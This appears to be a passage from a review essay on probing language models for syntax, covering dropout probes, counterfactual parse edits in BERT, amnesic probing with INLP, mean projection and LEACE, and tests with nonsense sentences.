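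The depth result is the clearest support in these experiments for the false-negative argument. Depth probes with dropout succeeded on the same model and sentences where ordinary depth probes failed. The information the model used was present in both cases, but the ordinary probe's edits did not change enough of it.

Tucker and colleagues conclude that the masked model also uses a depth-based representation, which goes a little further than their result supports. A word's depth is its distance from the root of the syntax tree, so any part of an embedding that encodes distances probably carries information about depth too. Dropout forces a depth probe to spread its weight over everything informative, which could include features that the model uses only for distances. Edits made with the probe would then change the output even if the model had no separate representation of depth. The depth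 probes did have smaller effects than the distance probes, which is consistent with this explanation but also with the model using a separate depth representation weakly.

To compare many settings at once, Tucker and colleagues measured the gap between the outputs after edits towards one parse and after edits towards the other, then averaged it over all layers. The gap generally widened with more dropout and with editing to a lower counterfactual loss. Both patterns appeared on the coordination and NP/Z sentences, and with both kinds of probe.

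A response that grows with the strength of the intervention is usually good evidence of a causal link, but here edits that reach the same loss can differ in size. Some of the advantage of dropout probes could come from larger edits, as in the linear example with two copies of a property. Comparing probes at equal edit size would show how much. But size alone cannot explain why the output favours "were" under one parse and "was" under the other.

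### Question answering

"The stranger saw the men and the women were tall" has two readings. If the stranger saw that both groups were tall, the answer to "Who was tall?" is "the men and the women". If the stranger saw the men, and the women were tall, the answer is "the women". Tucker and colleagues measured the probability that the answer starts in "the men". This probability should rise after an edit towards the first reading and fall after an edit towards the second.

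Ordinary depth probes gave noisy results, and ordinary distance probes had a small effect. Dropout made the effects larger and more stable. At layer 2, edits through ordinary distance probes shifted the model's predictions between parses by at most 2 per cent, while edits through probes with $\alpha = 0.5$ shifted them by roughly 20 per cent. (These figures are for a test set that is called "attachment" in the appendix text but "Coord." in the plot's caption.) The effect grew as $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 0.4, and every positive rate plotted did consistently better than no dropout.

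The study's most striking number is a tenfold difference at a single layer, but that layer was chosen as an illustration. The averages over all layers are a fairer summary, and they show the same pattern. On all three ambiguous test sets, depth probes without dropout had smaller average effects than those with any positive dropout rate.

The effects were smaller on the relative-clause and prepositional-phrase sentences than on coordination. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a weaker link between syntax and its answers for those constructions. But the edits may also have been smaller. Under Universal Dependencies, the two readings of "I saw the men and the women were tall" differ in three of their eight edges, and the distance between a pair of words changes by one edge on average. The two readings of the telescope sentence differ in only one of seven edges, and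 the average change in distance is about half an edge. The two readings of each relative-clause sentence also differ in one edge. A smaller edit gives the upper layers less to respond to, even if they use syntax just as much.

The strongest effects came from a type of sentence that nobody had tested on a question-answering model in 2021. The evidence for a reversal is weaker for the two constructions that produced the original null result.

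### Less accurate probes, larger effects

Dropout probes had these larger effects despite their lower parsing accuracy, and the least accurate probes often changed the model's behaviour the most. Chance in training does not explain the lower accuracy, because the standard deviations across seeds were below 0.01.

This is a problem for the common practice of judging a probe by its accuracy. A researcher who chose between these probes by parsing score would have picked $\alpha = 0$ every time and concluded that BERT makes little use of syntax when answering questions.

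Accuracy still matters. When Tucker and colleagues limited the ordinary distance probe to 30 passes through the training data instead of 100, it became less accurate and its small effect on question answering shrank further. A badly trained probe fails to capture the syntactic information, so its edits have little useful effect. A well-trained ordinary probe captures some of it, but perhaps too little. Extra training addresses the first problem and dropout the second, but only extra training raises the probe's accuracy.

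Eisape and colleagues later accordingly trained two sets of probes on GPT-2, one without dropout to measure parsing and another with dropout at $\alpha = 0.4$ to make the edits.

### The inference models

To test inference, Tucker and colleagues wrote prompts such as "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green", followed by "The keys are green". If "which are green" describes the keys, the second sentence follows from the first. If it describes the cabinets, the keys could be any colour, so the right label is neutral. An edit that moves the clause from "keys" to "cabinets" should therefore make entailment less likely.

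The experiments used distance probes with $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9 and edited the embeddings until the counterfactual loss reached set values between 0.05 and 0.3. No setting changed the predicted probabilities by more than 1 per cent, either in the model trained on MNLI or in the one also trained on HANS.

Both models answered "entailment" to every prompt, before and after the edits. McCoy and colleagues had already shown how a model comes to behave like this. MNLI contains 2,158 pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first and the label is entailment, but only 261 such pairs with a different label. A model can do well on this data by predicting entailment whenever the sentences share words. The BERT-base model they tested, which was trained on MNLI, labelled "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" as an entailment, and got every example of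 that type wrong. All the words of "The keys are green" appear in the sentence about the cabinets, so the same shortcut gives "entailment" for both parses.

If the models were using this shortcut, the null result is correct, because they did not use the parse for this decision and no probe could have shown that they did. But a constant answer can also hide an effect. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.9999, which is odds of 9,999 to 1. An edit that cut the odds twentyfold, to 500 to 1, would lower the probability only to 0.998, a shift of 0.2 per cent on the measure that Tucker and colleagues used. The masked and question-answering models did not have this problem, because their probabilities moved visibly in response to edits. For the inference models, the change in odds would have been a more sensitive measure, and prompts on which the models sometimes answered "neutral"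 would also have made the test more sensitive.

#### A model that does well on HANS

The HANS-trained model is harder to explain. On 486 prompts from that dataset, half of them entailments, the MNLI model scored 50 per cent by always answering "entailment", while the HANS-trained model scored 99 per cent. It correctly rejected inferences such as the one from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced". Counting shared words gives the wrong answer here, as does checking whether the first sentence contains the second. Rejecting this inference would seem to require knowing that the doctor is the subject of "danced".

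An easier way to do well on HANS is to learn its thirty sentence templates. For example, a model can learn that in a sentence of the form "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]", the second noun is not the subject of the verb. This rule requires only word order, not a parse tree. McCoy and colleagues acknowledged the problem when they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data of several models. Most of the models, including BERT, then did very well on HANS. To see whether BERT had learned anything more general, they left some templates out of training and tested it on those.

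After extra training on HANS, BERT did well on sentences that begin with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably", but scored 0 per cent on valid inferences from passive sentences, such as from "The lawyer was advised by the actor" to "The actor advised the lawyer". It had probably seen enough invalid passives in training to reject all passives. On a separate dataset of comparisons, which differs from HANS in vocabulary and construction, the extra training helped a lot with short sentences and a little with long ones. So training on HANS teaches BERT something beyond the templates, but 99 per cent accuracy on familiar templates is poor evidence that it parses them.

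Tucker and colleagues also edited both models' internal representations to encode the correct parse of the first sentence in each of the 486 HANS prompts. Neither model's accuracy changed significantly. The HANS-trained model had little room to improve because it got only about five prompts wrong. A better test of that model would be to encode a wrong parse, with "actor" as the subject of "danced", and see whether accuracy falls. The null result is more informative for the MNLI model, which got half the prompts wrong. Even there, the edits could have reduced the model's confidence in "entailment" without changing its answers.

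Tucker and colleagues claim only what their experiments justify, which is that they found no evidence of causal use in these models and that adding HANS to the training data "may not be enough" to produce it.

### Writing the correct parse into the question-answering model

The ambiguity tests show that an edit can move the model's answer from one acceptable reading to another. If the model uses the parse, giving it a better one should also be able to correct its mistakes. Tucker and colleagues tested this with 288 prompts in which the verb allows only one reading. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green", the verb "were" means that the keys are green, whereas "was" would mean that the cabinet is.

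They generated the correct parse from the template, used a distance probe to change the layer 4 embeddings to encode that parse, and ran the remaining layers to get an answer. They scored answers by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "the keys", then "the keys by the cabinet" gets partial credit under F1 but none under exact match.

The edits improved the model's answers without any retraining, and probes with more dropout typically improved them more. A disturbance unrelated to syntax would be unlikely to do this, because only one answer is right here, unlike in the ambiguity tests, and random damage to the embeddings would be more likely to lower the score than to raise it. Since the verb was in the sentence from the start, the improvement also suggests that at least some of the errors come from the lower layers failing to work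 out what "which were green" describes, rather than from the upper layers failing to use the parse once they have it.

Tucker and colleagues chose layer 4 by testing layers 1 to 7 on a smaller validation set with different words. These are the F1 scores at that layer.

| Dropout rate | Loss 0.05 | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| 0.1 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
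| 0.2 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| 0.3 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 75.8 |

At a loss of 0.2, raising the dropout rate from 0 to 0.2 increased F1 from 71.9 to 75.8 and exact match from 59.4 to 65.6. This comparison favors dropout more than most in the table. With each probe at its best setting, F1 was 75.8 with dropout and 73.4 without. The ordinary probe's F1 never exceeded 73.4 at any of the seven layers, so the choice of layer did not put it at a disadvantage. The table omits the unedited model, so these figures measure the difference between probes, not the total gain from the injection.

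They are also based on very few prompts. Nearly all the exact-match scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the validation set contained 64 prompts. In that case, the rise from 59.4 to 65.6 per cent is four more correct answers. A difference that small might disappear if the prompts used different words, so the 288-prompt test, for which Tucker and colleagues report medians and quartiles over five seeds, deserves more weight.

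Stronger edits sometimes hurt performance. At a dropout rate of 0.3, F1 fell from 75.8 to 67.2 as the counterfactual loss went from 0.3 down to 0.05, ending below the ordinary probe's score. On the main test set, the probes with the most dropout also did worse at the lowest losses. Tucker and colleagues suspect that these edits pushed the embeddings outside the range that the model's upper layers normally receive. The probe still produced an almost perfect parse from the embeddings, but the model could no longer use them well.

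On the agreement prompts, pushing the probe closer to the correct parse can, past some point, make the model's answers worse. This complicates the results from the ambiguous sentences, where lower losses and more dropout generally produced larger shifts, and a larger shift counted as a larger effect of syntax.

### What else changed after 2021

Several things changed between the two sets of experiments, so the question-answering result does not prove that the 2021 null result was a false negative caused by redundancy.

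| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-large | BERT-base |
| Question-answering data | SQuAD | SQuAD 2.0 |
| Limit on probe training | 30 passes | 100 passes |
| Edits stopped when | The loss had not improved for 5,000 updates | The loss reached a preset level |
| Ambiguous question-answering sentences | Relative clause, prepositional phrase | The same two constructions, plus coordination |
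| Dropout rate | 0 | 0 to 0.9 |

The 2022 experiments used the same models, sentences and training at $\alpha = 0$ and at higher rates, so comparing them isolates the effect of dropout. Dropout clearly increased the effect of the edits in BERT-base, but this does not show that it would have changed the 2021 result. Even without dropout, the 2022 distance probes had a small effect on question answering, partly because of the longer training and perhaps also because of the smaller model. Tucker and colleagues did not run the direct check, which would be to train dropout probes on the BERT-large model from 2021 and repeat the original tests.

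The test sentences also vary little. The 243 coordination sentences for the masked model all share one frame, with three possible words in each of five slots. The 256 coordination prompts for question answering come from eight slots with two options each. Those slots allow exactly 256 combinations, so none were left out, and half of the prompts must use the same noun twice, as in "the stranger saw the men and the men were tall". Few people would write that sentence, and it is an odd test of how a model resolves ambiguity. Because the sentences in each set are so similar, the results are closer to a single observation about one frame than to hundreds of observations about English.

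The error bars have a similar limitation. They show how much the results varied across five probes trained with different seeds, which addresses the worry that one lucky probe produced the effect. But Tucker and colleagues tested only one question-answering model, which they downloaded ready-made, and one model for each of the two inference datasets. Another model fine-tuned on the same data might depend more or less on its parse, and the error bars don't measure that variation.

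## The view that readable syntax is no sign of use

When Tucker and colleagues wrote new parses into two inference models, the models' answers stayed the same. One response to such results is to look for a better probe or a better test. Another is to accept the results and conclude that a network can carry a parse it never uses, so finding a parse with a probe gives no reason to expect the model to rely on it.

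People who hold this view accept that language models may use syntax, but argue that we cannot determine from probe accuracy whether the models do. Some of them trained models on tasks for which a grammatical property was useless, and could still read the property from the models. Others deleted a readable property from BERT and found that BERT predicted words just as well without it.

### Grammar that the task made useless

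In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) made tense useless for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. From the 392,702 training pairs in MNLI, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model tell an entailment from a contradiction. They built similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

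They then trained one model on the past-tense pairs and another on an equally large sample of the full dataset. They froze both models and trained probes to tell past from present in new sentences. The probes' training and test sentences used different verbs, so a probe could not succeed by memorising which verbs were in the past. These are the results for a network that reads the sentence in both directions and averages the vectors it computes. Random guessing would score 50.

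| Property | Probe accuracy, ordinary training data | Probe accuracy, property held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 |

Whether the property could help with the task made almost no difference. Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which already encoded grammar from earlier training on plain text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63 percent under both conditions. That is still 13 points above guessing, even when tense was no help with the task and the model had been trained on no other text.

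The same problem affects the question-answering version of BERT. It starts out as a masked language model that already encodes parse trees, so a tree that a probe recovers from it may be syntax left over from the earlier training.

Even in a simple artificial task, a network can encode information it doesn't need. Ravichander and colleagues used a model to classify pairs of strings, made of the letters a and b, by whether both began with the same letter. They inserted a c into a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. The model solved the task perfectly, and a probe could detect from its vectors, with 90 per cent accuracy, whether a string contained a c. Smaller networks did the task equally well but kept less of this information, which suggests that networks keep useless information partly because they have room for it.

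These networks were of an older, recurrent type, but the logical point doesn't depend on the type. It is less clear how far the point carries over to parse trees in language models. Nobody can hold syntax constant in ordinary text, and syntax helps to predict words, so using a parse could improve a language model's predictions, whereas using tense could not help the inference model with its task. The experiments show that it is unsafe to infer use from a good probe score, but they don't show how often that inference is wrong.

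### Deleting a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a direct test: remove the property from the embeddings and see how much worse the model gets at predicting words. Take dependency labels, which say whether a word is a subject, an object and so on. The experimenter trains a linear classifier to predict the label from BERT's final embeddings. For each label, the classifier has a direction $w$ along which the score for that label rises. Scaling $w$ to length 1 and subtracting the embedding's component along it,

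$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w,$$

leaves an embedding to which $w$ gives a score of zero, whatever the word. This is called projecting out the direction.

One round is rarely enough. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) point out that several directions can each capture part of the same property, so a new classifier can often recover it from what remains. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), is therefore to train a new classifier, project out its directions too, and repeat. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the latest classifier scored within one point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered embeddings to BERT's output layer and counted how often it still gave the right word.

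The repetition also deals with the redundancy that can mislead ordinary probes. If the first classifier uses only one of two copies of a property, INLP deletes that copy, and the next classifier finds the other, which INLP also deletes. If the model's predictions then stay the same, a surviving copy cannot be the reason, unless it is in a form that linear classifiers cannot detect.

A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret because almost any damage to an embedding makes predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. They removed the same number of random directions, which should reduce accuracy less if the property's directions matter. They also restored the property by attaching its true label to each altered embedding, as a 32-number vector, and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property probably explains most of the fall.

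| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | With true labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Type of named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
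| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Before any removal, word accuracy was 94.12 for the first three properties and 94.00 for the others, which came from a different dataset.

The last two rows are the best evidence for the sceptical view. Probes can read phrase boundaries from BERT with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, compared with about 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet BERT's own accuracy rose slightly when the boundary information was removed. From the probe scores alone, a reader would have expected phrase boundaries to matter about as much as parts of speech.

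However, the deletion happened at BERT's last layer, so it tested only whether the output layer uses phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them. BERT could also see the word it had to predict, which is why it scored 94 per cent before the deletion and why phrase structure could add so little. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy was 57.71 per cent before any deletion. Removing phrase starts lowered it to 56.89 and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.19, while random removal lowered it to 57.46 and 57.27 respectively. With the word hidden, deleting boundaries at a middle layer lowered accuracy more than deleting them at most other layers. So BERT does use phrase boundaries a little, mostly before the last layer.

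At the other end of the table, the drop from 94.12 to 7.05 does not prove that BERT depends on dependency labels. INLP removed 738 directions from an embedding with 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random accounts for 82 of the 87 points lost.

### What a correlation over six properties can show

Elazar and colleagues also compared the six properties and found that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the model. The rank correlation was 0.085 (printed in the paper as 8.5), with a p-value of 0.871. Other researchers often cite this as a general finding about probes, but six points are too few to support one. A rank correlation across six points has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so even a strong relationship would usually have gone undetected. A rough confidence interval around 0.085 runs from −0.8 to 0.8.

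The measure of importance is also a problem, because it may largely reflect how many labels a property has. Properties with more labels lose more directions in each round of INLP, and ranking the properties by how much their removal hurts word prediction gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, from 738 for dependency labels down to 22 for the ends of phrases. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties for this reason. If importance is instead measured as the loss beyond that caused by removing random directions, the same table gives a correlation of 0.58 with probe accuracy. That isn't significant either, but it hardly suggests that the two are unrelated.

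### The 2025 re-run

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the three properties whose data they could obtain. They removed each property with INLP and with two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE.

After INLP removed dependency labels, BERT's word accuracy was 8.74, compared with 4.67 after random removal. Removing fine parts of speech also reduced accuracy less than random removal did. By the standard of amnesic probing, there was no longer any evidence that BERT used either property.

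The reversal probably occurred because the control removed more information than INLP did. INLP took more rounds this time and removed 779 directions, though an embedding has only 768 dimensions. Random directions are almost always linearly independent, so removing 779 of them deletes everything, and the output layer gives the same answer every time. The figure of 4.67 fits this explanation, since across the two studies it appears in all three conditions where the control removed more than 768 directions. INLP's directions overlap more, and in the version with hidden words, removing 738 of them eliminated only 425 independent dimensions from the embeddings. The reversal therefore shows that INLP had destroyed too much for the comparison to work, and is weak evidence about dependency labels.

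#### Mean projection

Mean projection avoids the repeated rounds by using averages instead of a classifier. Suppose the average noun is at (2, 1), the average verb is at (0, 0), and a classifier separates them by the first number alone. After that number is deleted, the averages still differ in the second number, so a new classifier can still tell nouns from verbs. Mean projection instead deletes the direction (2, 1), which runs from the verb average to the noun average, so the two averages become the same point.

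Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, introduced mean projection and tested it by removing gender from word vectors. One projection removed gender as well as 10 to 15 INLP projections did. INLP seemed better on a few other measures, but mean projection matched it on those once they added some random projections. This suggests that INLP's later rounds mostly do random damage. For a property with many labels, the re-run used the direction from each label's average to the average of all the others, which meant 41 directions for dependency labels instead of 779.

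#### LEACE

The other method, LEACE, comes with a proof. A linear classifier's average score over a group of words equals its score for the group's average embedding. If every label has the same average embedding, the classifier's average score is the same for every label. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that equal averages are both necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from achieving a lower loss than a constant guess. They then derive the smallest edit that makes the averages equal:

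$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[x]$ is the average embedding. The matrix $W$ rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes what a linear classifier could use to predict the labels and changes the embedding as little as possible, measured by average squared distance.

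#### How much the labels matter

The table shows word accuracy in the re-run, with the word visible.

| | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 |
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.6 | 72.95 |
| Random control for INLP | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random control for mean projection | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
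| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

The random controls for the gentler methods stay near 94, so removing a few dozen random directions does almost no harm. Removing the directions that carry dependency labels causes a drop of 7 to 15 points. BERT does use these labels to predict words, but it depends on them far less than the original fall of 87 points suggested. Removing fine-grained parts of speech causes a larger drop, of 23 to 29 points.

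For dependency labels, the LEACE estimate of 7 points may be more accurate than the larger one from mean projection. After either method, a probe's accuracy on the labels was only 14.33, close to the 11.44 from always guessing the most common label. If both methods removed about the same amount of information about the labels, the larger loss under mean projection probably comes partly from damage to other information.

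Hiding the word makes the test closer to what BERT was trained to do. Accuracy then fell from 56.98 to 44.61 with mean projection and to 48.20 with LEACE. Because accuracy started lower, this drop of 9 to 12 points meant that BERT lost 15 to 22 per cent of its correct answers.

Restoring the true labels brought accuracy with the word visible to about 97 for both gentler methods and to 87 for INLP. This control also retrains the output layer, which may account for some of the recovery. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment, though they repeated some and saw similar results.

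A dependency label is also only part of a parse. It marks "girl" as a subject but doesn't identify the verb. Removing labels therefore does not test whether BERT uses the tree that a distance probe recovers.

### Other models, other layers

LEACE changes a network's representations so little that it can be applied at every layer in turn, which stops later layers from rebuilding the property from what earlier ones left behind. Belrose and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech this way from left-to-right models. In Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction error rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while random removal left it at 0.62. In Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20. Predicting words from their frequency alone would have given 2.66, so removal must have damaged more than Pythia's handling of parts of speech, which makes the LLaMA result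 more convincing evidence of use.

The same study gives the sceptics some support. When the experimenters removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, the effect was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers. A researcher who used probe accuracy to find where BERT relies on parts of speech would have chosen the wrong layers.

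Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, removed attention heads from GPT-2 instead of directions from its embeddings. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one word to another, and the smallest GPT-2 has 144 of them. For each of five linguistic properties, they searched for the 96 heads that best supported reading the property from the model. They then deleted those heads and measured the model's loss, or prediction error, with the remaining 48.

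| Heads deleted | Loss | Accuracy in reading the property from intact GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.42 | |
| 96 at random | 6.94 | |
| For semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 7.04 | 85.46 |
| For types of phrase | 7.17 | 86.66 |
| For parts of speech | 7.21 | 94.28 |
| For coreference (what "it" refers to) | 7.39 | 90.54 |
| For named entities | 7.64 | 93.81 |

Deleting any of the properties raised the loss more than random deletion did, but random deletion alone accounts for over 80 per cent of the rise in each row. At a loss of 3.42, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely words, compared with about 1,000 at 6.94. The experiment therefore compares models that barely work, and a difference of 0.23 for types of phrase is little evidence of how GPT-2 uses them when it is intact.

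Li and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not reflect a property's importance, because parts of speech rank first on accuracy but third on loss. The two rankings do differ, but the other four properties are in the same relative order in both, and the rank correlation is 0.7. Five data points are too few to prove the claim or disprove it.

### When distance and depth are readable but idle

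The experiments described so far removed labels. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, instead tested distance and depth, the quantities that structural probes estimate. They trained tiny two-layer networks on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])", where the model must close the most recently opened bracket. Each string has an exact tree, so the true distances and depths are known. The networks closed 98 to 100 per cent of long-distance pairs correctly.

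Removing the two directions most important to the distance probe had no effect on the network's accuracy. Removing eight lowered it by 1.5 points, whereas removing eight random directions lowered it by 49. In harder versions of the task, blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy by 97 points, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 1.4. The network solves the task by attending to the matching bracket, apparently without using the distance or depth encoded in its final embeddings.

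This is the clearest case of a structural probe recovering information that a model can do without, but the probe could barely recover distance to begin with, which weakens the example. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, and their squared error was larger than if it had always predicted the average. Depth was easier to recover, with a correlation of 0.67.

The probes also used the final layer's embeddings, which are computed after the network has already attended to the opening bracket. When Sharma and colleagues removed the distance probe's directions from the vectors that determine attention, the share of attention going to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 or more, from nearly 1. The network therefore used directions in one part that it left unused in another, as also seems to happen with phrase boundaries in BERT.

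The gap between what can be read from a model and what the model uses also appears outside syntax. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the relation between a concept and the broader concept it belongs to is often readable in Qwen3 14B, a recent left-to-right model, but that editing this relation gives only weak control over the words the model predicts.

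### Removing a parse and swapping it for another

Some removal experiments suggest that models do use syntax. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained small models to translate sentences or turn them into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects. The test sentences attached them to indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The models got 47 per cent of these translations and 55 per cent of the formulas right. Using LEACE to remove either phrase boundaries or dependency labels from every layer made the models much less accurate. A pruned version of each model scored about 91 per cent, and removal cut its accuracy almost to zero in three of the four cases. The exception was removing dependency labels from the pruned translation model. Kumon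 and Yanaka conclude that the pruned models combine syntax with a shortcut that does not need it.

They chose removal because it doesn't require an alternative parse for each sentence. Swapping one parse for another, as Tucker and colleagues did, is informative only when the wording allows both parses or the experimenter knows which one is right. Removal works on any labeled text, so it can measure how much a property matters across a whole corpus.

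Removing a property cannot show whether the model uses it in the way that grammar requires. If removing syntactic information makes BERT fill the blank in "The man saw the girl and the dog ____ tall" with "rotate", the information mattered. But BERT might have used it only to work out that a verb such as "was" or "were" belongs there, and chosen between the two by looking at the nearest noun. Swapping the encoded parse for another tests that choice, because the verb should change with the parse.

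The errors after removal give some indication of what a property was for. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information with the word hidden, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 per cent, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent. In some sentences, "and" became "rotate" and "of" became "say". BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the removal, and for 3,982 afterwards. We would expect this if BERT used parts of speech to decide what kind of word to predict. But this is evidence about word classes, and no similar pattern of errors would reveal which noun a phrase attaches to.

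The two methods can therefore produce different results for the same model without contradicting each other. In BERT, the swaps guided by dropout probes moved predictions the way the new parse required, while removing dependency labels reduced accuracy by only 7 to 15 points. A model could use its parse whenever the choice of word depends on it and still lose little accuracy without it, because in most sentences the neighbouring words are enough to predict the word.

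## Whether the interventions change syntax and nothing else

When Tucker and colleagues swapped one parse for another inside BERT, its predictions moved in the direction that the new parse required. For this to be evidence that BERT uses syntax, the swap must have changed only the parse. But the probe might rely on information besides syntax, in which case an edit guided by it would change that information too. Or the edit might disturb unrelated parts of the embedding while changing the parse. Both concerns are more serious for dropout probes because they draw on more of the embedding than ordinary probes do.

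### What the probes read

A probe could link "dog" to "chased" because dogs often chase things, even if it had no information about sentence structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested for this with sentences that are grammatical but meaningless. They took the test sentences of an English treebank and replaced words with invented ones where they had one with the right grammatical form, producing sentences such as "I povicated your briticists very much". Function words and endings such as "-ed" remain, so an English speaker can still parse the sentence.

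They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT), and then tested them on the nonsense sentences, which have the same syntax trees as the originals. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, scored by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances between words in the tree. The second, the perceptron probe, has the same form but is trained to predict the correct tree rather than the distances. It was scored by UUAS (undirected unlabeled attachment score), the percentage of the tree's edges that the probe predicts correctly.

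Every probe did worse on nonsense sentences. UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average, although BERT stayed 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that used only each word's identity and position. The structural probe lost more of its advantage on its own measure, where a baseline that ignores the words and always gives the most typical tree for a sentence of that length does fairly well. BERT's lead over that baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 from linking every word to its neighbour. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that these probes use meaning to predict syntax and should not be cited to support claims about syntax, but they draw no conclusion about the models.

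The drop may overstate how much the probes rely on meaning. When a model split a word into pieces, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the embedding of the first piece. The "-ed" of "povicated" would normally fall in a later piece. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its embedding of the first piece contains nothing about the ending, which may be why GPT-2 did worst. BERT and RoBERTa can use the ending, but the models themselves may parse invented words less well than real ones.

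Dropout doesn't solve the problem, since these probes were all trained with it, at rates between 0.1 and 0.8. The experiment included no probes trained without dropout, so it doesn't show whether dropout makes a probe rely more or less on meaning.

#### Distance, depth and number

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues studied which features of a sentence cause probes to make errors. They trained structural and Polar Probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and of two left-to-right models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Llama 2. They tested the probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 artificial sentences. Accuracy fell with the distance between the two linked words in the sentence and with the depth of the link in the tree. Adding adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link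 by about 40 percentage points at a distance of three words. At a depth of ten, the probes did no better than raw distances between embeddings.

The predictability of the words had little effect on probe accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this to suggest that probes should be more accurate on nonsense than on long or deep links, which seems to conflict with the results on invented words. Both results could hold if accuracy depends on what the words mean but little on how predictable they are. "Telescope" may be unexpected in a given sentence, but the model still has information about what people do with telescopes, and it has no comparable information about "briticists".

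They also found that in sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe often attached the verb to "cat", the nearer noun. It did so more often when the two nouns matched in number (both singular or both plural) than when they differed. Either the probe uses number as a cue to attachment, or the model's own parse is less clear when the nouns match. Either way, information about number affects the distances that the probe predicts. This matters for the interventions because Tucker and colleagues measured their edits to the masked model by whether it predicted "was" or "were", which also depends on number.

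#### Is there anything left besides the words?

If probes can exploit word meaning, perhaps the syntax that they find in BERT is only a by-product of it. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, tested this by running a probe backwards. Instead of predicting syntax from embeddings, their encoding probe predicts embeddings from known features of each word. They measured the share of variation in the embeddings that it failed to explain:

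$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total variation and $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the variation the prediction leaves unexplained. If syntax added nothing to word meaning, removing the syntactic features would leave this share unchanged. In BERT-base, removing them raised the share, but removing the features for word meaning raised it more.

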